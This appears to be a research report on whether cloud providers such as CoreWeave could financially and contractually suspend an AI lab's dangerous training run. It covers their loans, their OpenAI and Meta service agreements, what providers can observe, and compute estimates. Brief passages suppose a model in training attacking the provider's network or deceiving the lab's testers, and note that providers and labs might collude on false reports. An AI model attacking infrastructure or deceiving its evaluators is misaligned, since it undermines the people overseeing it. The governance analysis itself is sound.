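DDTL 5.5 shows that such an agreement is possible. The contracts backing it last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five, so lenders already accept that customers will change. When the contracts end, CoreWeave may renew them or lease the capacity to others, provided it meets conditions in the loan agreement. This makes it easier for CoreWeave to refuse a renewal, but does not necessarily allow it to replace a customer halfway through a contract.

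Early repayment could be expensive even if CoreWeave had the cash. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0 lets lenders who demand repayment in the first year also collect a "make-whole" premium, which generally compensates them for lost interest. The premium is 2% of the repaid amount in the second year and 1% in the third. An event of default under DDTL 4.0 also requires repayment of the loan.

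A default can also spread through the cross-default clauses in DDTL 4.0 and 5.0, which turn a default on certain other debts into a default on these loans. Whether trouble over OpenAI's contract could affect Meta's loan this way depends on which debts the clauses cover. Trouble is more likely to spread through the parent. Cape Fear Advisors report that the parent guarantees every DDTL except 4.0 and one of the two borrowers' obligations under 3.0. Lenders with a guarantee could ask the parent for money if a subsidiary ran out.

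DDTL 2.1 leaves even less room to pass the cost on to lenders. A change to the customer contracts behind that loan cannot reduce the scheduled repayments unless the lenders agree. If CoreWeave and one of those customers settled a dispute by shortening the contract, the subsidiary would still owe the same amounts on the same dates but have less income from that customer to pay them.

But a default does not force lenders to act. They can waive it, and often have good reason to, because used chips without a customer may sell for much less than the debt. A modest precedent for flexibility dates from 2025, when data-centre delays held up a large order. The customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value (Fortune, 2025). About seven weeks later, every lender in DDTL 3.0 signed the amendment, which set new dates for the loan's financial tests.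 That loan may not have been tied to the delayed order, and lenders would probably be less patient with a provider that could deliver but chose not to.

Lenders could also undo a refusal. If they took over a subsidiary's shares, they would control the company that owned the chips and, in a deal like OpenAI's, held the customer contract. They could then hire another operator and restore the lab's access, so a provider could lose its data-centre equipment and still fail to stop the lab from using it. OpenAI's order refers to an "Interparty Agreement", which may be the kind, common in project finance, that lets lenders keep a contract in force after the borrower defaults. A takeover would probably take months, so it might come too late to save a particular training run.

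### CoreWeave's total debt

In early 2025, CoreWeave's main lenders were those behind its delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). Its total debt then grew from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46.9 billion in September 2026, and the seven DDTLs account for about $17.6 billion of that, or a little under 40%. The common description of CoreWeave as borrowing mainly against its customers' contracts is therefore out of date.

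Most of the new debt in 2026 was parent-company borrowing or financing from equipment suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, these made up $17.9 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in the first nine months, including $14.5 billion of unsecured bonds, some of them convertible into shares. No particular customer's contract backs these bonds.

But unsecured lenders also depend on the customers. Each project pays its own DDTL first, and the parent needs the money left over to pay its bondholders. If CoreWeave refused a large customer, the parent could lose that surplus and have to support the subsidiary at the same time. The parent also faces large repayments soon, as the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the September quarter.

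CoreWeave's interest expense has grown with its debt. Net interest was $310 million in the September 2025 quarter and $536 million in the March 2026 quarter. It reached $640 million in the June quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026), and $846 million in the September 2026 quarter. Revenue grew slightly faster between March and September, so interest fell from 26% of revenue to 23%. Interest was still about four times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million, which leaves the company little profit to absorb the loss of a customer.

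Investors became more reluctant to lend in the autumn of 2026. Wheatley notes that CoreWeave's shares were sliding before it announced its results on 10 November, and investors also saw its bonds as much riskier than before. The effective rate on its older senior notes was 10%. By November, its junk bonds yielded about twice the 7% to 7.5% it expected to pay on a new loan backed by customer contracts, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina, which implies a yield of around 14% to 15%.

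CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027. He expected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt in that period. Instead, CoreWeave plans to rely on contract-backed loans, customer prepayments, supplier financing and its own cash flow. It says loans for individual deals can finance 70% to 100% of the related equipment.

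The plan lowers CoreWeave's interest costs but makes it more dependent on its customers. Unsecured bondholders lend against the whole company, which can lose one customer and keep most of its revenue, whereas a DDTL lender relies on one or a few contracts and usually has rights if those contracts fail. If CoreWeave carries out the plan, the share of its debt tied to named customers will probably start rising again.

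### Advances from customers

Customers also finance CoreWeave directly by paying before they receive the service. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion in deferred revenue, or money for services it had not yet provided. It recorded another $1.5 billion as "customer liabilities".

Global Data Center Hub puts customer advances at $2.1 billion for the September 2026 quarter, which is plausible. Deferred revenue added $575 million to CoreWeave's cash in the March quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors put the total from prepayments at $3.5 billion for the first nine months. If the deferred revenue and prepayment figures measure the same thing, CoreWeave received about $2.9 billion in the June and September quarters together. Advances of $2.1 billion in the September quarter would leave about $0.8 billion for the June quarter.

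The roughly $9 billion in advances expected by February 2027, under contracts that customers have already signed, would be far larger. CoreWeave said that 70% of its deals in 2026 included prepayments, and that some customers had paid for the whole contract in advance.

An advance can make a short suspension easier for the provider, because a customer that has already paid cannot withhold the money and has to negotiate or sue to get it back. OpenAI appears to be in the opposite position under Phoenix 1, where it receives the service first and pays much later.

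Advances probably have the opposite effect when a contract is terminated. The customer could demand a refund for the service it had not received, and the provider might already have spent the money on chips. In March 2026, CoreWeave's unrestricted cash was about a quarter of what it had collected in advance. It could not have repaid all its customers at once, and even a single large refund might have forced it to borrow.

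Advances also give customers influence over the provider's next project. A lab that objected to a suspension could pay what it owed on existing contracts but refuse to prepay for new ones. CoreWeave would then need to borrow more or build less. This threat becomes more serious as CoreWeave stops issuing unsecured debt, because that leaves it with fewer other sources of money.

### Customers that own shares

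Some customers also own part of CoreWeave. The unnamed "strategic customer" that received $350 million of CoreWeave shares in March 2025 was almost certainly OpenAI. Fortune reported that OpenAI's contract that month, worth nearly $12 billion, gave it a stake in the company.

OpenAI's stake, which Fortune called sizeable, was less than 2% of CoreWeave's shares, too small to give OpenAI much influence over shareholder votes. The shares were worth about 3% of the contract's maximum value, so they resemble a discount. They also gave OpenAI a reason to avoid harming CoreWeave, since a dispute that pushed down the share price would cost OpenAI money. This is unlikely to have affected its behaviour much, because the stake was so small relative to the contract.

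CoreWeave says Jane Street expanded its business with the company in early 2026 and then invested $1 billion in its shares. CoreWeave never has to repay that money. OpenAI, by contrast, received shares as part of a purchase.

Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips and already owned shares in the company, invested another $2 billion in 2026. It has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If CoreWeave terminated a lab's contract, this agreement might provide some income while CoreWeave looked for another customer. However, the agreement's initial value of $6.3 billion is too low to replace a contract the size of OpenAI's or Meta's for its full term. It would probably not help if CoreWeave only suspended a lab's service, since the lab would still have the right to the capacity.

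### Borrowing by Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe

Other neoclouds also borrow against their customers' contracts. When Nebius announced a large contract with Microsoft in September 2025, it said it would pay for the equipment partly with cash flow from the contract and partly with debt secured against the contract. It expected better loan terms because of Microsoft's creditworthiness. CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 is based on a similar arrangement, with Meta as the customer.

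Lambda's borrowing of about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease also relies on a hyperscaler. Lambda's $35 billion contract with Anthropic will need far more equipment. If Lambda borrows against the contract to buy that equipment, its lenders will depend on Anthropic, which accounts for 70% of Lambda's backlog. Suspending Anthropic could then threaten both most of Lambda's expected income and the repayment of most of its debt. CoreWeave has several large customers and loans, so it would be less likely to face both problems by suspending a single lab.

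Crusoe raised $3.9 billion from shareholders in September 2026. Shareholders can object to a refusal and try to replace the managers, but they cannot declare a default or take the chips when a customer stops paying, so their money gives a provider more freedom to refuse than a DDTL does. Crusoe's freedom also depends on its loans. As a private company, it does not have to publish their terms, so outsiders cannot run the kind of test that is possible for CoreWeave and OpenAI.

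## Reading the contract for a right to suspend or terminate

A neocloud that could afford to cut off a large lab would still need a contractual right to do so. Under its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare metal, CoreWeave has almost no right to act on its own against what OpenAI does with the machines. The two chief executives signed the agreement on 7 and 8 May 2025, and its main text is public apart from some redacted terms.

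The Phoenix 1 order behind DDTL 3.0 falls under the separate agreement of March 2025, which the loan documents show CoreWeave has since amended. At the value CoreWeave (2025) announced, that agreement makes up more than half of what OpenAI committed that year. The same companies negotiated the March and May agreements within about two months, so the terms may be similar, but the May text does not prove what CoreWeave is allowed to do under Phoenix 1.

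### When CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI

Section 2(d) of the May agreement begins with a general ban. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason" unless one of these exceptions applies:

- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires the suspension.
- A regulator that oversees CoreWeave or its affiliates makes a legally binding demand.
- Both companies have agreed to an outage, for example for planned maintenance.
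- Force majeure, an event beyond CoreWeave's control, stops it from providing the service.
- OpenAI has not paid its bills (section 11(a)).
- OpenAI itself asks for the suspension, under the attached security standards.

None of these lets CoreWeave act on its own judgement that a training run is dangerous, on a warning from an outside evaluator, or on an informal request from a government official.

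The force majeure clause probably doesn't offer CoreWeave a way round the ban. It covers war, pandemics, power cuts, government restrictions and "any other similar unforeseeable event". The listed events all prevent a supplier from performing, but during a dangerous training run the power would be on and the machines would be working, so CoreWeave would be choosing not to perform. The clause also excludes events that CoreWeave could reasonably circumvent.

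The exception for unpaid bills is narrow too. It does not cover fees that OpenAI disputes in good faith, and it applies only after OpenAI has received notice and missed a deadline, whose length CoreWeave has redacted. CoreWeave also could not easily disguise a suspension as maintenance, because even critical maintenance requires at least 24 hours' notice and the agreement limits how long it may last.

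Section 2(d) does not list protecting CoreWeave's own systems as a ground for suspension. Section 4(b) even lets OpenAI probe those systems for weaknesses and do malware research on them, as long as it takes reasonable precautions and shares the results. If a model in training began attacking CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave would have no express right to cut off the machines running it. It could cite its duty to take "all appropriate steps" after a security incident, in consultation with OpenAI, but section 2(d) does not list that duty as a ground for suspension either.

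When an exception applies, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately, explain the cause and use its best efforts to restore the service. If the cause is a court or law enforcement order, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order. So if a court ordered CoreWeave to stop a training run, CoreWeave might have to help OpenAI challenge the order.

OpenAI generally owes nothing for service it does not receive during a permitted suspension. It must keep paying only if a legal order or regulator's demand caused the suspension and OpenAI's breach was the sole reason for it. Take-or-pay therefore gives CoreWeave little protection during a suspension. If the March agreement has the same rule, most suspensions would also lower the contract realization ratio that DDTL 3.0's lenders check every month.

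### Unlawful use and the acceptable use policy

OpenAI has to obey the law and follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of its service. Under many contracts, a serious violation of either duty would be a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. The May agreement prevents CoreWeave from ending the contract on that ground.

Under section 3(a), a material violation of the order form, the maintenance policy, two data-handling agreements or the technical documentation counts as a material breach. The acceptable use policy is missing from this list, and the omission looks deliberate because the sentence just before it includes the policy among the rules that OpenAI must follow. But section 13(a) treats any breach of the publicity rules as material, so an unauthorised press release could give CoreWeave grounds for termination that a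 prohibited use of its chips could not.

Section 9(c) goes further. If OpenAI or its users break the law or the acceptable use policy when using the service, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is indemnification, and it may not terminate the agreement or the order because of that use. Indemnification means OpenAI pays CoreWeave's legal costs, damages and approved settlements if someone else brings a claim against it. The agreement's liability cap does not apply to this indemnity, so it could protect CoreWeave well against lawsuits.

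But an indemnity doesn't prevent harm. It covers third-party claims, and a dangerous training run may harm nobody until someone uses or steals the model. When stopping the run would be most useful, there might be no claim and so nothing for OpenAI to pay.

CoreWeave has no right to stop a dangerous run on its own initiative. If the run is lawful and within the policy, CoreWeave has no breach to act on. If the run is unlawful or violates the policy, section 9(c) bars termination, and section 2(d) bars suspension until a court, law enforcement agency or regulator requires it.

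CoreWeave's lawyers could try to avoid the ban on termination by relying on the end of section 9(c), which preserves each side's right to terminate the agreement "in accordance with its terms". They might argue that an unlawful run also broke another promise, such as OpenAI's warranty that it complies with sanctions. This could work if there was a separate breach, but a court would probably reject the argument if the other breach were just the same unlawful use under a different name, because accepting it would leave the ban with no effect.

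CoreWeave could also rely on the order of precedence, which ranks the contract's documents in case they conflict. In the May agreement, order forms come first, then exhibits, then the main text. The acceptable use policy is an exhibit and is not public. The version on CoreWeave's website, *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), allows CoreWeave to suspend or terminate a customer if it decides in its "good faith discretion" that the customer has violated the policy. If OpenAI's version includes that sentence, CoreWeave could argue that the sentence outranks the ban in section 2(d).

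OpenAI would have the stronger case, because section 9(c) applies despite anything to the contrary in the agreement, which includes its exhibits. The lawyers who wrote section 9(c) are also unlikely to have left such a sentence in OpenAI's version.

Under Section 3(b), if OpenAI learns that one of its users has caused a violation, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to suspend that user's access. CoreWeave has no matching power to suspend OpenAI's access.

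### How long termination would take

Termination would usually be too slow to stop a training run, even if CoreWeave had valid grounds. Under section 10(b), either company may terminate for a material breach, but it must first give notice and allow the other time to fix the problem. CoreWeave has redacted the length of this cure period. A company making its best efforts to fix a breach can get extra time, unless the breach is non-payment.

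Section 10(e) then requires CoreWeave to keep serving OpenAI for a transition period after termination, regardless of which side ended the contract or why. OpenAI can shorten this period, but CoreWeave must provide at least a minimum period, the length of which is redacted. If the cure period were 30 days and the minimum transition period 90 days, for example, OpenAI could keep using the chips for about four months after receiving notice, long enough to finish many training runs. After a termination for non-payment, CoreWeave has to continue the service only if a further condition, which it has also redacted, is met.

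Once the transition ends, CoreWeave must use its best efforts to sell the servers or rent them to someone else, and must deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI still owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough, the two chief executives must agree on how much effort is appropriate.

CoreWeave kept better protection against OpenAI running out of money. It can terminate if OpenAI enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, and OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it learns that it is likely to become unable to pay its fees within the next four months. The agreement does not require a similar warning about a dangerous model.

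CoreWeave can still decline new business. Both companies must agree to each order form, and no visible clause obliges CoreWeave to accept another, though redacted terms could give OpenAI an option to expand.

### What CoreWeave would owe for suspending anyway

CoreWeave could also suspend service to OpenAI without a right to do so and defend itself in court. New York law governs the contract, and both companies have agreed to use courts in New York County and waived a jury trial, so a judge would decide the case.

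OpenAI would probably ask first for an injunction ordering CoreWeave to restore access. To get one quickly, it would generally have to show that it was likely to win the case, that money could not repair the harm, and that refusing the order would harm OpenAI more than granting it would harm CoreWeave. CoreWeave could present its evidence of danger in reply. The judge might then have to weigh that evidence within days, with little technical knowledge, against a contract that clearly forbids the suspension.

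OpenAI could also claim damages. Section 8(a) caps each company's total liability at an amount CoreWeave has redacted, and Section 8(b) excludes lost revenue and indirect losses. If both limits applied, OpenAI could recover mainly direct losses, such as the extra cost of renting replacement chips, up to the cap. CoreWeave would also have to indemnify OpenAI if OpenAI's own customers sued over the breach, for example because their service went down.

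Neither limit applies to "willful misconduct" or gross negligence. A suspension is deliberate, so if every deliberate breach were wilful misconduct, CoreWeave's liability would be unlimited. It could then have to pay for revenue that OpenAI lost because a model was late, if OpenAI could prove the amount.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, interpreted similar wording more narrowly in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). A supplier had, for its own financial reasons, deliberately abandoned a software contract with the insurer Metropolitan Life. The contract excluded consequential damages except those arising from intentional misrepresentations, "willful acts" or gross negligence. Metropolitan Life argued that abandoning the work on purpose was a wilful act.

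The court disagreed. Because the phrase appeared alongside misrepresentation and gross negligence, the judges read it to mean similarly wrongful conduct, in which the supplier intends to harm the customer at least partly by breaking the contract. Deliberately breaking the contract out of financial self-interest did not qualify, so the limit on damages applied.

This helps CoreWeave, since its contract also lists the exception alongside gross negligence, and "misconduct" suggests wrongdoing even more strongly than "acts". If a supplier that breaks a contract to save money can keep its limit on damages, a court should let one that breaks a contract to protect the public keep it too.

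But OpenAI could argue that Metropolitan Life's loss was a side effect of the supplier's wish to save money, whereas a provider that suspends a training run on safety grounds wants to stop the customer's project, and that interruption is the harm OpenAI would sue over. CoreWeave would answer that it wanted to prevent harm to others, not to injure OpenAI. The 1994 decision does not settle which description of intent should count.

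The cap would probably hold if CoreWeave had specific evidence of danger, preferably from an independent source, and suspended only the run concerned, for only as long as it needed to get answers. It would be less likely to hold if the two companies were already in a price dispute or if CoreWeave refused to explain itself. A provider that suspended a lab to rent the chips to someone else at a higher price would fit the 1994 precedent more closely than one that acted out of concern for safety.

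A good motive would not excuse the breach, even if the contract's cap on liability held. Contract damages in New York compensate the customer for its loss, and the supplier's reasons generally do not change the amount. CoreWeave's public terms set the cap at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If OpenAI had a similar cap and was one year into a five-year order with even payments, the cap would be about a fifth of the order's value.

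A wrongful suspension could also give OpenAI a right to terminate, but not until the cure period ended. If CoreWeave restored the service before then, it could argue that it had cured the breach and that OpenAI could claim only damages. A suspension of a few days would therefore put much less of CoreWeave's backlog at risk than an open-ended one.

### Meta's agreement

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the provider much more freedom to suspend or terminate. The companies signed it in December 2023, but CoreWeave did not publish it until Meta's order of September 2025. Meta placed another order, worth about $21 billion, on 31 March 2026, which CoreWeave reported was under the same agreement.

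Section 2(d) of this agreement lets CoreWeave suspend Meta at its "sole discretion", and without liability, for emergency maintenance, to comply with a government or court demand, or to protect the security of its network and hardware. If a model in training attacked CoreWeave's systems, CoreWeave could suspend Meta immediately. The clause would not cover a model that was dangerous only to other people.

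To act on dangers to others, CoreWeave would have to rely on the acceptable use policy. Any use that violates the policy breaches Meta's agreement, which contains nothing like the ban on termination in section 9(c) of OpenAI's. If Meta's version of the policy matches the one on CoreWeave's website, CoreWeave could suspend Meta after deciding in good faith that a violation had occurred.

It is unclear whether a training run could violate that policy. The policy prohibits software and other technology that may damage computer systems, which might describe a model with strong hacking skills. It also prohibits content that creates a risk to public safety. Meta would argue that CoreWeave wrote these rules in 2021 for malware and harmful web content, and that section 2(d) lists all the permitted reasons for suspension. Meta's agreement also gives the main text priority over the exhibits, while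 OpenAI's does the opposite.

CoreWeave might be able to clarify the policy on its own. Meta's agreement refers to the policy at a web address and attaches the version current at the time. CoreWeave reserves the right to change the policy by posting a new version. It could use that right to try to add a rule about dangerous training runs, though Meta might insist that it had accepted only the attached version. This would not work with OpenAI, because its agreement refers only to the attached version.

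Termination would also be less expensive for CoreWeave. If it properly ends the agreement because of Meta's material breach, Meta must pay all the remaining fees on its orders, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the servers to others. Under these terms CoreWeave would lose almost nothing, but Meta would dispute a bill for billions of dollars. It could argue that the breach was not material or that the payment was an unenforceable penalty.

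Meta would be entitled to less than OpenAI after a wrongful suspension. Its agreement excludes compensation for lost profits, business interruption and "cover", which is the extra cost of buying the same service elsewhere, and places a redacted cap on other losses. The visible text has no exception for wilful misconduct, although a redacted sentence might contain one. Even without one, New York courts would refuse to enforce such limits for malicious or bad-faith conduct, under a principle the Court of Appeals set out in *Kalisch-Jarcho v. City of New York* (1983).

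Less is known about Microsoft's contract, which dates from February 2023 according to notes on CoreWeave by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. CoreWeave published a customer agreement when it applied to list its shares in March 2025, and the customer may well be Microsoft, by far its largest at the time. Under that agreement, CoreWeave can end an order on 30 days' notice if someone claims that the service infringes their intellectual property. Meta's agreement gives CoreWeave the same right. OpenAI's agreement allows CoreWeave to modify the service or obtain a licence, but not to end the order.

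### The terms that small customers accept

Customers without a negotiated contract have far less protection. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), CoreWeave may suspend a customer's reserved capacity as soon as it discovers a material violation. It may also cancel the order, effective at the end of the month in which the violation occurred. The customer gets a refund for the unused part of the term, but CoreWeave reprices the earlier months at its on-demand rates and subtracts any difference from the refund.

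Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* similarly allows it to suspend a customer immediately and without notice for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activities, and to delete the customer's content. "Harmful" is broad enough that Nebius could plausibly apply it to a dangerous training run. Large customers such as Microsoft may have negotiated different terms.

People who try CoreWeave's service through its ARENA evaluation programme have the weakest position. CoreWeave may suspend their access at its sole discretion and terminate their agreement at any time, with or without cause. They must also take part in regular check-ins about their use of the service.

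The table compares CoreWeave's right to suspend each kind of customer.

| Customer | Binding legal order | Unpaid bills | Threat to CoreWeave's network | Unlawful use or policy violation | CoreWeave's judgement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Yes | Undisputed bills, after notice | No express right | No | No |
| Meta, December 2023 agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
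| Customers on public terms | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes, as a policy violation | Yes | No |
| ARENA trial users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CoreWeave can suspend a small customer as soon as it decides in good faith that the customer has violated its policy. Under the May agreement, a court ruling that OpenAI's use was unlawful would not allow CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI unless the court or another authority also required the suspension. The customers that CoreWeave can most easily suspend are the least likely to be training the most advanced models.

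### What order forms and redactions could change

In both OpenAI's and Meta's agreements with CoreWeave, an order form overrides every other document if they conflict. An order form could therefore add to CoreWeave's rights under the master services agreement or take them away.

This probably makes little difference to whether CoreWeave has a right to suspend OpenAI's service, because OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to give back in an order form what sections 2(d) and 9(c) had carefully removed. The redactions matter more to how long a termination would take and how much a wrongful suspension would cost, because they hide the cure period, the transition period and the liability cap.

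The order forms could matter more for Meta. Meta signed the master services agreement before placing orders worth billions of dollars, and it may have demanded stronger protection as the sums grew. If its later order forms contain a ban like OpenAI's, CoreWeave's apparent freedom to suspend Meta does not extend to that capacity.

Some of this secrecy is written into the contract. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to disclose the terms of the May agreement in a regulatory filing, though OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold consent. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of CoreWeave's published contracts, lists master services agreements without naming the customers. Lambda and Crusoe are private companies and need not publish their contracts, so it is unclear whether Lambda could suspend service to Anthropic.

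### Bargaining power or ordinary caution

OpenAI may have used its bargaining power to remove a right that CoreWeave normally keeps. CoreWeave's public terms and its agreement with Meta both treat a policy violation as a breach, so it evidently wanted that protection when it wrote its own contracts. But it had a strong reason to give way in 2025, because OpenAI offered it a way to depend less on Microsoft.

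Or OpenAI may simply have asked for what any buyer of critical infrastructure would want. It uses CoreWeave's machines to train models and to run a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which a sudden suspension could shut down. CoreWeave's public policy also makes a customer responsible for its end users' violations, even unintentional ones. With that many users, some violations are almost certain, so without section 9(c) CoreWeave might always have had an excuse to leave a contract worth billions of dollars.

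CoreWeave had its own reasons to accept such a clause. Lenders are more willing to finance equipment for a contract that neither side can easily end. CoreWeave also sees little of what runs on bare metal, so it may have preferred an uncapped indemnity to a duty to police its machines.

Meta's contract suggests that very large buyers do not automatically get a clause like OpenAI's, so caution may not be the whole explanation. Meta has far more money than OpenAI, yet its master services agreement gives CoreWeave wide discretion to suspend, and Meta placed its $21 billion order under that agreement after OpenAI had obtained better terms. But the comparison is weak, because Meta's order forms may contain extra protection, and its agreement covers managed cloud services as well as bare infrastructure.

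Ordinary caution explains section 2(d) well, since any company that depended on a supplier for a major product would want to prevent that supplier from stopping the service at will. Caution is a weaker explanation for section 9(c), because OpenAI could have protected itself against the misconduct of a few users by asking for notice, time to remove them and an exception for minor violations. The clause it obtained also covers serious unlawful use by OpenAI itself, which is more likely a result of bargaining power.

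Reducing a neocloud's dependence on one lab would not necessarily restore its right to suspend, because even a provider with hundreds of customers might accept a clause like section 2(d). A less dependent provider would have a better chance of refusing section 9(c). Without that clause, it could terminate for serious unlawful use, although the cure and transition periods could still allow a training run to finish.

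## What a provider can know about a customer's training run

A provider that could afford to stop a training run, and had the right to, would still need a reason to do so. CoreWeave can tell how heavily OpenAI's machines are being used, but it has little way to tell what they are computing, and its contract with OpenAI restricts what it may record about them. It might let a dangerous run continue because nobody had told it of the danger.

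### What the machines reveal

A provider always knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, because it sends the bills. It also runs the building, so it can measure the power going to the servers and the volume of data crossing its network. It can see less of what happens on the servers, because a bare-metal customer runs its own software.

CoreWeave has a closer view of customers on its managed service, which includes more of its own software. It maintains the operating system image and chip drivers, and checks the hardware continuously. An Nvidia monitoring tool comes pre-installed on every server, according to CoreWeave's *Hardware observability*. On the product page *More visibility, fewer issues*, CoreWeave promises customers the same view that it has of measurements including each chip's temperature and power use and the traffic between each server and the internet.

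OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers only bare metal, so CoreWeave may see less of OpenAI's work. For example, Weights & Biases says its tool for linking hardware faults to particular training runs does not work on CoreWeave's bare metal clusters. CoreWeave must still repair OpenAI's machines and meet availability targets, so it needs at least uptime and error figures.

These measurements could show that thousands of chips had worked in step for six weeks, but not whether the resulting model could write malware or whether the lab's testers had caught it deceiving them. That information is in the lab's code, training data and test results, and in the model's behaviour.

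CoreWeave may be better placed to learn some of this information than a company that only rents out computing power. It completed its purchase of Weights & Biases on 5 May 2025, two days before OpenAI signed the agreement (CoreWeave, 2025). Labs use Weights & Biases' software to record how their training runs are going, and Davis Polk's *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases* lists OpenAI and Meta among the software's users. But customers can run the software on their own servers, and owning the company does not entitle CoreWeave to read their records. CoreWeave's support engineers may also learn about a run when they help to fix it, though they would probably learn more about its faults than about any danger it poses.

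### What OpenAI's agreement lets CoreWeave collect

Section 4(a) of the May agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting or using OpenAI's data, except as the law or a binding legal demand requires. The definition of data covers anything that OpenAI uploads, creates or stores in its part of the service, so it should include model weights and test results as well as training data. Under Section 4(d), CoreWeave has no "obligation (or right)" to assess the data for information subject to specific legal requirements. CoreWeave also may not try to work out OpenAI's source code or algorithms.

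Under Section 4(i), the only statistics CoreWeave may collect are those related to its own performance, such as uptime, response times, error rates, capacity utilisation and security events. These must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information.

This could stop CoreWeave from using its existing measurements to work out what OpenAI is training. Confidential information includes what either company learns about the other "through inspection or observation", and OpenAI would surely argue that this covers the timing and size of an unannounced run. CoreWeave could reply that capacity utilisation is on the permitted list. That would justify recording how busy the chips are, but it is a weaker defence for analysing the pattern of use to identify a particular run.

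CoreWeave has more freedom to look for attacks on its own systems. The agreement requires it to monitor those systems for break-ins and other suspicious activity, so it might well notice if a model in training tried to break into its network. It would be much less likely to notice that a model had learned to help users make weapons.

Sharing a suspicion could be riskier for CoreWeave than suspending service over it. The agreement's liability cap and its exclusion of lost revenue do not apply to breaches of confidentiality. If CoreWeave told a journalist about a run it had observed, or told an official without a legal demand, OpenAI could seek unlimited damages, whereas damages for a wrongful suspension might stay under the cap.

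### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use cloud providers to oversee AI companies, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They propose four roles:

- As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would keep information on who used how much computing power, which investigators could consult after an accident.
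- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their use of the machines matched what they had declared.
- As enforcers, they would restrict customers who broke the rules, for instance by withholding chips until a lab proved that it had notified the government of a large run.

The proposal relies mostly on information that providers already have. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of companies including CoreWeave and Lambda. The table summarises their findings.

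| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting |
| Billing | Number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computation a run could have used |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | The type and size of the work |
| Server | How busy the chips and memory are | Some do | The same, more precisely |
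| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | What the lab trained, and on what |

A provider can easily cut off a whole account, but Heim and colleagues conclude that it cannot yet single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. It might be able to tell from traffic patterns which servers are working together. If it can't, it might have to stop everything else the lab is doing on its machines, including serving ordinary users, to stop one run.

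A provider could ask customers to declare the purpose of any very large order, compare the declaration with its measurements, and investigate if they did not match. Checking finer details, such as which tests a lab had run, would require "confidential computing", in which special hardware lets a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. The method was still unproven for this purpose in 2024, and it works only if the lab agrees to take part.

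Heim and colleagues describe their proposal as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. They warn that customers could disguise their work or split it among several providers, and that the patterns used to identify training will change as training methods change. US law at the time gave no explicit authority to make a provider stop a customer's run because the model might later be misused. Providers and regulators also had no formal channel for discussing such a run.

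They also warn that a provider and a lab with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their examples are Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic. A neocloud that earns much of its income from one lab could have a similar incentive, even if neither owns a stake in the other.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write AI safety rules into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, signed a year later, instead removes CoreWeave's right to terminate over prohibited uses.

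### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used from little more than its bills:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves on average.

Suppose a lab rents 60,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure for a chip like Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 34%. The total is 60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues use the same number of chips, days and utilisation but arrive at 10²⁶, which implies a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴. The higher peak speed used here therefore makes the total about 60% larger.

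The other inputs are no more certain. The lab may use only some of the chips for its largest run and the rest for smaller experiments or serving users. It may also train with less precise numbers, which lets the chips do roughly twice as many operations per second. A bill for 60,000 chips over 90 days is consistent with all three estimates in the table.

| Estimate | Chips in the run | Peak operations per second | Utilisation | Days | Total operations |
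|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 10¹⁵ | 25% | 45 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Middle | 60,000 | 10¹⁵ | 34% | 90 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| High | 60,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50% | 90 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is about 24 times the low one. Measurements of how busy the chips are would narrow the range, and traffic between servers would help show how many of them belonged to the run. Power readings help less, because power use is not proportional to computation. If the lab did part of the training at another provider, even the high estimate could be too low.

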